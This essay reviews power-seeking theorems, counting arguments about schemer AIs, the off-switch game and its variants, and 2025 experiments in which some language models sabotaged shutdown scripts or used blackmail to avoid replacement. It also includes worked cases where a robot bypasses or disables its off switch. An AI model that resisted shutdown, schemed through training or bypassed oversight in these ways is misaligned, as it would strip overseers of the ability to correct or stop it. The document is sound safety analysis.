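Thorstad also argues that permutations are "motivationally inert". If an agent values shutdown at 3, two states in one room at 2 each, and two states in a second room at 1 each, it will shut itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s would produce an agent that prefers the second room. But the first agent acts on its own values, and the other agent's existence gives it no reason to act differently.

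Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, considers whether an agent's uncertainty about its rewards can support the power-seeking theorems. Such an agent maximizes expected reward given its beliefs, which already account for any shuffled reward function it considers possible. So the theorem has to be about designers, who might easily have produced an agent with shuffled values. Thorstad calls the missing assumption "designer neutrality", meaning that designers have no particular tendency to choose good reward functions.

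The version of the theorem that covers beliefs about rewards has the same problem. It holds for most permutations of a developer's distribution over reward functions, but the actual distribution may be an exception.

In Thorstad's example, a man can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If the values were swapped, he would prefer to rob her. If blackmail and murder are added as options, helping her is best in only a quarter of the ways to assign values to the options, but he is no more likely to hurt her than before.

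A defender can point out that we know a lot about how evolution and upbringing tend to make people care about old ladies, while nobody has shown that training a neural network has the same effect. Thorstad thinks that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that it should shut down rather than disempower humanity. But an agent can know what morality requires and not care, and the 2024 paper treats moral understanding and moral motivation as separate questions. Both his optimism and the pessimistic conclusion therefore require a theory of what training does.

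Another of his objections seems weaker to me. He says the theorems treat agents as wise enough to take over the world but simple enough for reinforcement learning to describe. A Markov decision process describes the problem an agent faces without specifying how the agent thinks, so the theorems would also apply to a sophisticated reasoner if its goals and circumstances fitted the model.

The theorem still supports a limited but useful point about the burden of proof. In environments that meet its conditions, an agent that accepts shutdown has goals from a minority of the possible arrangements, so something must have selected those goals. Thorstad more or less agrees, writing that the result shows "at most that some judgment should be applied during the design of artificial agents".

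### Counting schemers

Arguments about scheming also go from a claim about most goals to a claim about what will probably happen. A schemer is an AI that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses two counting arguments for expecting schemers.

The premise of the strict counting argument is that a model with almost any long-term goal could scheme and would get high reward by doing so, while a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that do well in training, and, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a weaker version, which he calls hazy. On this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless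 someone has a reason why training would avoid all of them. He admits that this is "not especially principled".

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answered with a parody counting argument. A network that generalizes has to give the right outputs on new examples, while one that only memorizes its training data can give any outputs on them. There are therefore far more ways to memorize than to generalize, so by the parody's logic, training should produce networks that memorize.

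They work through a case in which a network learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums. The training data contained 992 problems, which leaves

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 10^430,096,561

functions that get every training problem right. The fraction that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to calculate. Networks trained on this task generalize anyway.

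Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on unseen data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on unseen data while getting almost everything right on the training data. The bad networks often had parameters similar to those of the good ones. Ordinary training still produced a network with 98.5% accuracy on unseen examples, even though there were bad solutions all around it.

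The parody refutes the inference from "there are more of them" to "training will probably produce one". Belrose and Pope then put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That doesn't follow from the parody, because refuting an argument for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. They offer other evidence, for example that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it gets a chance to escape. But they present this evidence only briefly, and it seems much too thin to support a number that low.

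Carlsmith replied with an analogy. Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know nothing about his tastes, it is reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. If you then learn that he recently went golfing, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, you have learned that he likes golf, but not much about where he eats. Similarly, the discovery that training avoids memorization is evidence against scheming only if the two share something that training avoids. Carlsmith said he hadn't yet heard a good account of what that would be. A schemer pursues the same goal before and after training, so it isn't obviously like a network that memorizes.

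I think Carlsmith is right that, despite the parody, his hazy argument is still some reason not to dismiss scheming. But we can't use it to choose between a probability of 5% and one of 50%, and he agreed that direct evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh it.

### Why a count needs a measure

A measure assigns a weight to each possibility, so that weights can be added up where a simple count would treat every possibility alike. For scheming, the relevant sum is

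P(schemer) = Σ P(training produces n), over all networks n that scheme

Suppose there are 900 networks that scheme and 100 that don't. If training is equally likely to produce each of them, the probability of a schemer is 90%. If training is 81 times as likely to produce any given non-schemer as any given schemer, the weights are 900 and 8,100, and the probability falls to 10% even though the number of each kind of network hasn't changed.

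*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a blog post from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to show that "random" has no definite meaning until someone says how the choice is made. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. If you choose the chord's two endpoints at random, the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3. If you choose a random radius and a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2. If you choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4. Similarly, the answer in Dreamland moves from 1% to 90% when the modeller divides up the possibilities differently.

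Some defenders of counting arguments agree about this and say that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that one should count settings of a network's parameters, not functions. Many different settings can produce the same function, and simple functions tend to have more of them. Something similar happens with programs written as strings of 30 binary digits, if the computer ignores everything after the program ends. A 10-digit program leaves 20 digits free, so 2^20 strings, about a million, run it. A 20-digit program leaves 10 digits free, so only 2^10, or 1,024, strings run it. A string picked at random is therefore about a thousand times more likely to run the shorter program. A count of this kind can predict that networks generalize, so the parody doesn't apply to it.

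But it isn't clear what this count implies about scheming. One defender argued that "pursue some arbitrary goal" is a shorter instruction than "be helpful", so simplicity favours misaligned goals. An opponent could say that deception takes extra machinery, because the network has to represent both the truth and the false account it gives. Carlsmith himself considers discussions of simplicity "often problematically vague". Hubinger has identified a better thing to count, but he agreed that nobody understands the parameter space of real networks well enough to carry out the count.

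An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, raised in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, shows that training can change the measure. An agent trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of the training levels, the problem went away. A huge number of strange rules would also have fitted those few extra levels, but the agent learned none of them.

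Defenders can reasonably reply that this agent was too simple to know it was in training. A system that knows this and has long-term plans might behave well under any set of training examples, because good behaviour serves whatever goal it has. More varied examples then wouldn't reveal which goal that is. Whether training produces such a system before it produces good goals is an empirical question, and I think it is the most important one in this dispute.

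Researchers also disagree about whether networks have goals that can be counted. Counting goals makes most sense if a network has something like a slot for a goal, connected to general machinery for achieving whatever goal is in it. Belrose and Pope think this is unlikely, because keeping such flexible machinery takes a lot of resources and a network does better by specializing. They regard goals as a description of behaviour. Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do explain some behaviour. In his example, he buys a plane ticket to New York because he wants to go there and knows the ticket will help. This dispute also affects what Turner still claims for his theorems, because the theorems require an agent with an internal ranking of outcomes.

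### Shutdown avoidance in language models

Researchers now have some evidence about how trained systems behave when they face shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and kept working, in some cases despite instructions to allow the shutdown. That year, the AI developer Anthropic placed models in a fictional company that planned to replace them, and some resorted to blackmail to prevent it.

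These results count against the view that language models would never do such things. Thorstad's evidence for optimism was a conversation in which he asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A model's answer about what it would do is weak evidence of how it acts during a task.

But several things could explain the behaviour in the shutdown experiment:

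- The models may have been confused about their instructions, which asked them to finish the problems and also to accept being interrupted. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the models they tested complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority.
- Training may have directly rewarded getting around obstacles. A model that has received reward for completing tasks despite broken software may treat a shutdown script as one more thing to fix.
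- The models may have been imitating stories, since their training data include a lot of fiction about machines that refuse to die.
- The models may have worked out that they couldn't finish the task if they were off. This is the explanation that instrumental convergence suggests.

The explanations make different predictions. If the cause is confusion, clearer instructions should remove the behaviour in every model. If training rewarded getting around obstacles, the behaviour should appear mainly in tasks that resemble the training tasks. If a model is imitating fiction, its behaviour should depend on how dramatic the scenario is. And if a model is reasoning about its goal, it should find unfamiliar ways to stay on, and should stop resisting shutdown when shutdown no longer interferes with the task. The 2025 experiments don't settle which explanation is right, and more than one may be. They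 also provide much less evidence about whether models accumulate resources than about whether they avoid shutdown.

Omohundro's informal argument from 2008 already predicted that AI systems would try to stay switched on, and the theorems predicted nothing more here. Neither experiment tests any of the conditions that the mathematics added. The theorems also don't predict how often a given model will resist shutdown, or that rewording the prompt will change the rate.

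A more relevant experiment would train many agents on shuffled versions of one reward function, in an environment with the symmetry the theorems require, and count how many avoid shutdown. Researchers could then repeat it in a one-way street, where the theorems and the slogan about keeping options open make different predictions. If the agents behaved as the theorems predict in both environments, that would be evidence that the results extend from optimal policies to trained ones, at least in small environments. These experiments would still not show which reward functions developers will choose, or what goals a language model will learn from them.

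## Testing power-seeking results by changing their assumptions

In robustness analysis, a researcher varies a model's assumptions one by one to check whether its conclusion depends on the false ones. Several power-seeking results rest on different assumptions, but their agreement may not be evidence about real AI systems.

### Agreement among false models

The ecologist Richard Levins made the classic case for the method in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every ecological model distorts something, so a single model can't show whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins recommended building several models that share a biological core but simplify it in different ways. He thought that if they all led to the same result, it probably didn't depend on the details of any one model.

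The philosopher William Wimsatt, in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), showed why it matters whether models are independent. Biologists had built a series of models of group selection, in which evolution favours traits that help whole groups survive. In most of the models, group selection was a weak force. But many of them included the assumption that migrants from all the groups mix in one pool before founding new groups, which removes much of the difference between groups that group selection depends on. The results agreed because the models shared this assumption, and Wimsatt called such agreement pseudo-robustness.

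Michael Weisberg, in *Robustness Analysis* (2006), added that researchers should look for the structure that the agreeing models share. They can then make the conditional claim that the result follows if this structure is present and nothing interferes. Determining whether a real system has the structure requires evidence from outside the models.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober had objected to Levins in 1993. They argued that if one of the models is true, anything they all imply is true, but if every model is false, it is unclear why their agreement should count as evidence. Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni replied in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010) that economists make many assumptions only to make the equations solvable. Getting the same result after replacing these assumptions should reduce the worry that one of them produced it. Jay Odenbaugh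 and Anna Alexandrova answered in *Buyer Beware* (2011) that modellers often replace one false assumption with another and leave others in place throughout. They regard robustness analysis as a way to discover hypotheses, not to confirm them.

Even on the more optimistic view, agreement among models does not support an assumption they all share. So what the power-seeking results have in common matters more than how many there are.

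### Resources in separate regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents the earliest of these models, which is very different from Turner's. Its universe consists of separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and an action may use up resources or produce more. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and follows the strategy that maximizes their sum.

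Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, so that every state of it has the same utility. Suppose also that the region offers a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that returns all the resources it uses and yields some extra. If the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. A further theorem covers regions that the agent does care about. Write Δu for the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states:

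gain elsewhere > Δu → every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, whether it is a 0 or a 1, to gain a unit of energy, and can use a unit to flip another bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, but 1s count for more in some regions than in others. Suppose a 1 is worth 2 points in the region where humans live and 5 points in another. Burning a human 1 to turn a 0 into a 1 in the other region loses 2 points and gains 5, so the agent does it if it has no source of energy that loses fewer points. If the weights were reversed, burning the human 1 would lose 5 points and gain 2, so the agent would leave it alone.

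The weights come from outside the model. Thorstad is right that if designers gave the human region a large weight, the agent would move resources into it, but this would not make the region safe. The agent would set as many of the region's bits to 1 as it could, even if the inhabitants wanted some 0s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect a bad outcome for humans because they think human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. The theorems don't support that assumption, and developers who train a system on human judgements are trying to make it false.

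The model is more useful against the physicist Frank Tipler's claim that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. In the model, even when resources are abundant elsewhere, the agent still strips a region it doesn't care about as long as it has some use for the extra resources and stripping the region yields more than it uses up. Anyone who agrees with Tipler therefore has to argue about how many resources it would take to strip Earth, or about what the agent values.

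Each of these theorems applies to any utility function that meets its condition. Unlike Turner's theorems, they contain no count of possible goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares go on to write that most agents will have a strong incentive to acquire resources, but "most" requires such a count.

### Agents that do not optimize

The original theorems assume that the agent's policy is optimal, and critics attacked this assumption more than any other. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces it with a condition called retargetability.

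Suppose Pac-Man can end up in three ways: a ghost kills him, he escapes and reaches an apple, or he escapes and reaches a cherry. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. The table shows how many of the six lead each decision rule to favour death, that is, to make death more likely than survival.

| How the agent chooses | Favours death | Favours survival |
|---|---|---|
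| Always the highest utility | 2 | 4 |
| The highest with 60% probability, each of the others with 20% | 2 | 4 |
| Always the lowest utility | 2 | 4 |
| At random, ignoring utility | 0 | 6 |
| Always death | 6 | 0 |

A decision rule is retargetable from death to survival if, whenever its inputs make it favour death, swapping some of them makes it favour survival. Here the inputs are the utilities of the ghost, the apple and the cherry. If an agent that maximizes utility favours death, swapping the ghost's utility with either the apple's or the cherry's makes it favour survival. Two arrangements of the utilities favour death, and these swaps turn them into four different arrangements that favour survival. In general, if n swaps always work and never produce the same arrangement twice, the inputs that favour survival outnumber those that favour death by at least n to 1. The result doesn't cover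 only one agent, the stubborn one in the last row, because no swap changes what it does.

The result is therefore very robust, but the third row shows that its meaning has changed. An agent that always picks the outcome it likes least survives as often as one that always picks the outcome it likes most. Survival is common under all these rules because two of the three outcomes involve it, whatever the agent's reasons for choosing. An agent that chooses at random usually survives too, but not because survival helps it achieve a goal, so it would be odd to call this seeking power.

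The theorem is more informative when the decision-maker is a training process, with a reward function as its input and a trained policy as its output. Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods are easier to retarget. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an older algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for treasure in other rooms could not make it leave. An algorithm that explores well can learn to go wherever the reward is. Similarly, they suggest, present systems may seem safe only because no reward function could yet train them to resist being switched off.

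This improves on a theory of optimal policies because it allows for training that finds imperfect ones. But Turner and Tadepalli don't prove that the training of advanced systems is retargetable in the relevant way. They call it speculation that different rewards would give such a system different internal goals. They also still count over shuffled inputs. They can exclude inputs they consider implausible, but the permitted inputs must still include the swapped versions, and each permitted input counts equally.

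### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for the effect of training. They assume that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, which may differ from the reward function the developers used. The possible goals are all those for which the agent's behaviour in the training states was optimal, and they assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any of them.

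The agent now reaches a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. It can shut down, which gives it the shutdown state's reward once, or carry on to states it can visit repeatedly. Training didn't constrain the rewards of these unfamiliar states, so shuffling those rewards produces another goal that fits the training data equally well.

Suppose shutdown has a reward of 10 and another state has a reward of 4. If discounting makes repeated visits to that state worth twice its reward in total, carrying on is worth 8 and the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 4 and carrying on worth 20, so the agent avoids shutdown. If such a swap works for n states, then, ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the possible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90% when n is nine.

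Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax. One of these, that rewards are zero or positive, is easy to test by hand. If an agent's only alternative to shutdown is a state where it can stay forever, and its discount factor is 0.9, then staying is worth ten times that state's reward.

| Rewards to assign | Shutdown gets the higher reward | Shutdown gets the lower reward |
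|---|---|---|
| 10 and 4 | 10 against 40: stays on | 4 against 100: stays on |
| −1 and −7 (the same, minus 11) | −1 against −70: shuts down | −7 against −10: shuts down |

Subtracting 11 from both rewards reverses the agent's choice in each case, although the ranking of the two states and the difference between their rewards stay the same. Non-negative rewards are therefore a critical assumption. If every further step has a negative reward, the agent has a reason to enter a state that ends the process. Turner's results about long-run average reward don't have this problem, because there the agent keeps receiving the shutdown state's reward forever.

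The assumption of an equal draw is harder to defend. Krakovna and Kramar illustrate their set of possible goals with CoinRun, the coin game from Langosco's experiment. They mention two types of goal that fit the training data, reaching the coin and reaching the end, but by their definition the set also contains a vast number of goals that assign arbitrary rewards to unfamiliar levels. A goal drawn at random from the set would probably be one of those, and the agent would head for arbitrary places when the coin moved. The real agents still ran to the end, so training did not behave like an equal draw in this example.

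The theorem also stops applying if the agent has encountered the shutdown state during training, because training then constrains that state's reward. Developers could therefore include shutdowns in training, although an agent might still treat an unfamiliar kind of shutdown as a new situation.

### Random desires and later choices

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, drops reward functions. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the whole world might turn out. He draws these numbers independently at random. Each world's number has the same expected value and is equally likely to fall above or below it.

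In a one-off choice between two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is survival and the other is destruction. With more options, some biases appear. Suppose one option leads to a single world for certain, while each of two others is a coin toss between two further worlds. If the numbers follow a bell curve, Sia picks the certain option about 37% of the time, slightly more than the 33% an even split would give. Averaging two random numbers tends to produce a middling one, so the certain option is more likely than either coin toss to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst.

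Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, towards choices that allow more choices later, and towards keeping one's present desires, but none towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. In an online discussion of the paper, he explained that not wanting one's desires changed is different from wanting to retain them. If Sia dies, she hasn't retained her desires, but she hasn't changed them either. The bias towards keeping desires is in dispute, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

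Much of the difference between Gallow's result on survival and the others comes from how he represents survival, so his result does not refute them. He gets even odds by treating survival as a single act with fixed consequences. If surviving lets Sia make further choices, the bias he finds towards acts that allow more choices later favours survival. A realistic model should include those choices, so his even odds are not a good estimate of how often a random agent would choose to survive.

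*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) centers on later choices. Its agent maximizes expected utility as it moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. The agent can have any utility function over the outcomes, so the result doesn't require utility to be a discounted sum of rewards. Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that an agent can bring about.

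To model an agent with unknown goals, he draws its utility function at random, under three conditions:

- Symmetry: shuffling the utilities among the outcomes does not change how likely they are.
- Regularity: the draw doesn't rule out any region of possible utility functions.
- Non-uniformity: there is zero probability that the agent values every outcome equally.

If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the position also extends the range of lotteries in every direction, so that the agent can improve its chances whatever it wants, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney applies this to survival. With some idealization, an agent that survives could do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had died, so survival offers every lottery that death does.

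Real choices almost always rule out some possibilities, so Tarsney also compares positions after relabelling their outcomes, much as Turner does. This comparison is less reliable. Suppose one option gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to outcomes A, B and C. Another lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). After swapping the labels A and B, the second option contains the first plus an extra lottery. But the agent takes the first option whenever it prefers A to B, which is half the time for a random agent, so the extra lottery doesn't make the second option a more likely choice. Tarsney shows that more than half of random agents choose the position with more power if, after relabelling, the larger range surrounds the smaller one on every side.

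### Why power has no complete ranking

Tarsney then proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one a random agent will prefer. His proof compares two kinds of power over ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/12. The table shows the best expected utility that two types of agent can get.

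| What the agent values | Eliminate one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes at 1, one at 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| One outcome at 1, nine at 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Shuffling the utilities changes which outcome is the one bad or good one, but doesn't change either preference. Symmetry is therefore not enough to decide between the two positions, and a prediction requires information about how the agent's utilities are spread. The two utility patterns violate regularity, but Tarsney can approximate them as closely as he likes with distributions that satisfy it.

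This limits what anyone can predict from the idea that agents seek power. For example, if an AI system must choose between computing resources and legal protection, either might give it more power, depending on what it wants.

Tarsney thinks prediction is easier when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no position can be better for an agent that cares only about outcomes. Expected utility changes gradually as the available lotteries change, so a position close to absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent might accept large risks to reach it if it would otherwise have very little influence, but it might not if its prospects are already good or if seeking power has serious downsides. Tarsney expects the result to predict much less in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't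 hope for absolute power.

Tarsney's result about near-absolute power is the most relevant of his results to fears of an AI takeover. But it depends on whether an AI could get into such a position and what it would have to give up to do so, and neither question is about the AI's goals. Tarsney's measure, like Turner's POWER, also doesn't imply power over other people. In his example, friends ordering a pizza all have absolute power over the order because each would defer to any of the others. One person's power limits another's only when they want different things and refuse to defer.

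### The assumption that stays fixed

| Work | What is different | What survives | How it treats goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Regions and resources | Agents strip a region when the gain elsewhere is large enough | One utility function at a time, with weights set from outside |
| Turner and Tadepalli | No optimality | Most inputs favour the larger set of outcomes | Every permitted shuffle counts equally |
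| Krakovna and Kramar | Goals must fit the training data | Most goals favour avoiding an unfamiliar shutdown | An equal draw, with shuffled rewards in new states |
| Gallow | Desires about whole worlds | Three biases, but none towards survival or resources | Independent draws that favour no world |
| Tarsney | Decision trees and arbitrary utilities | A larger range of options attracts agents, but many positions have no ranking | A symmetric draw |

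In four of these five models, the agent is no more likely to favour one outcome than another, at least among outcomes that training hasn't covered. The models are also less independent than they may appear in the table. Thorstad notes that most of the power-seeking theorems, apart from the one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, build on Turner's original model.

Suppose an agent can reach ten outcomes, one of which is shutdown, and picks the one it values most. If we assume symmetry, so that each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent has a 10% chance of choosing shutdown. Replacing a Markov decision process with a decision tree gives the same figure. If we instead assume that training makes shutdown the favourite 60% of the time, both models give 60%. Both models assume the probability, so their agreement, an example of what Wimsatt calls pseudo-robustness, is no evidence that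 the probability is correct.

Tarsney defends symmetry as a way to represent ignorance about an agent's goals, which is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the agent. But developers' choices make some goals more likely than others, as with Turner's shuffled rewards, and developers' mistakes could make power-seeking more common than symmetry implies. For example, training on long tasks might reward systems for keeping themselves running. Without symmetry, the danger could be greater or smaller, and we can't determine which from these theorems.

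Some of the results don't assume symmetry. The theorems about regions hold for each utility function separately, and so does Tarsney's argument that no position is better than absolute power. His comparisons in which one position offers everything another does, and more, don't need symmetry either. But an agent seldom keeps all its old options when it gains new ones. When a choice closes off some options, predicting what the agent will do depends on how likely it is to want them, and the other results use symmetry to determine that likelihood.

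Even an agent offered absolute power might dislike the act of seizing it. Tarsney leaves such preferences out of his model, but suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. This applies the same symmetry assumption to actions instead of outcomes.

Krakovna and Kramar's model can be used to test the assumption directly. Researchers could train many networks the same way, put each in an unfamiliar situation with an option to shut down, and record how often they take it. If the equal draw were roughly right, small agents in environments that meet the theorem's other conditions should avoid shutdown at least about n/(n + 1) of the time. If they avoided it less often, researchers could replace the equal draw with one that fits the measured frequencies and check how much of the conclusion still holds.

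## The off-switch game and its assumptions

The power-seeking theorems describe agents that are certain of their goals, so they learn nothing about those goals when a person reaches for the off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what changes if the agent is trying to serve a person but is unsure what that person wants. AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The paper tries to derive corrigibility from the agent's goal, without adding it as a separate rule.

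### Why an uncertain robot waits

A robot is considering a single action, whose value to a human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the off switch, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0

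The robot's goal is the human's utility, so both players get the same payoff. A human who decides correctly allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger. A robot that doesn't wait has to choose between acting and switching off on the basis of U's average. Its incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

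Δ can't be negative. For every value of U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least the larger of E[U] and 0. Δ is strictly positive if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1.

act: 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 20 = 7

switch off: 0

wait: 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 0 = 9

Although the robot is 90% sure that the action is good, it gains 2 by waiting because the human's veto prevents an expected loss of 2. This gain requires the veto to depend on U. If lightning instead disabled a waiting robot half the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth 3.5 and the robot would do better to act.

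### When the human makes mistakes

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad, then

wait: 0.9(1 − ε) · 10 − 0.1ε · 20 = 9 − 11ε

Acting is better once ε exceeds 2/11. The limit depends heavily on how confident the robot is.

| Robot's probability that U is −20 | Act | Wait | Error rate above which it bypasses the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 9 − 11ε | 18% |
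| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1ε | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01ε | 0.2% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 − 10ε | 0 |

The more a robot learns about what the human wants, the less reason it has to defer to a supervisor who makes mistakes, and a robot that is certain tolerates no mistakes. But some uncertainty may be hard to remove. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) includes a lemma about a person whose action would be best for either of two goals. Even if the person is perfectly rational, an assistant that sees the action can't be sure which goal the person has.

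A human who vetoes good actions can give the robot a reason to bypass the switch. In the first row, this happens when the human vetoes more than 2/9 of the good actions, even if they catch every bad one. Mistaken approvals can't by themselves make bypassing the switch worthwhile, because a robot acting alone would have taken the same bad actions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human, who is less likely to err when more is at stake. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that

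Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and when the human's choices respond more sharply to U. The second is the value that the overrides would lose if they were random. The paper's example of a negative Δ is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is nearly sure what it should do, and the toddler's use of a big red button would depend little on whether the car was driving well.

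A designer might make the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

"The Off-Switch Game" also acknowledges that the human's decision is the only source of information about U in its model. Suppose the human errs 5% of the time, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 8.45. If the robot could instead disable the switch, study the matter and then decide with a 3% error rate, that would be worth 8.67, so the robot would disable the switch.

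### When the robot's model is wrong

The robot's probabilities are correct in these calculations. Suppose instead that the action is bad 10% of the time, but the robot believes that it is bad only 1% of the time, and the human errs 5% of the time.

| | Act | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Value according to the robot | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| Actual value | 7 | 8.45 |

The robot bypasses the switch, and the human is worse off by 1.45. The theorem describes what the robot will do given its beliefs, so the human benefits only if those beliefs are accurate enough.

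*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a worse error, in the formula that turns the human's preferences into rewards. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general setting in which a robot helps a person while learning what the person values. In Carey's game, an unknown parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, because of a programmer's sign error, the robot's formula gives the risky action a value of 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

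The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so an order from the human may change its beliefs about θ but not what it does. In 5% of cases the result is a loss of 50, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever orders the human gives. Adding a shutdown option worth 0 doesn't help, because the faulty robot compares it with 2 or 54.

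Carey then tries a repair in which the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders. The human can then get an expected value of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting down any robot that disobeys. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which the button doesn't work, it does. Another repair, utility indifference, gives the robot as much reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. The robot then accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would reduce its reward at all, but avoids the button if doing so would increase its reward even slightly.

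These examples don't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the robot has the right model. Carey objects to this assumption because people need an off switch in case the designers have made a mistake, such as giving the robot the wrong model. Carey recommends making shutdown depend on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on a correct prior and reward function. The game shows that learning from the human can't be relied on to correct errors in the prior or reward function, but it doesn't show how common those errors are.

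### When each side has private information

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption but keep a perfectly rational human and a shared payoff. In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows which of two operating system versions the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

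| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the average is −1, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is 2, so the person agrees. The expected payoff is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern:

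¼ · (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) = 7/4

This is the best they can do, so an assistant that serves a rational person perfectly sometimes bypasses the switch.

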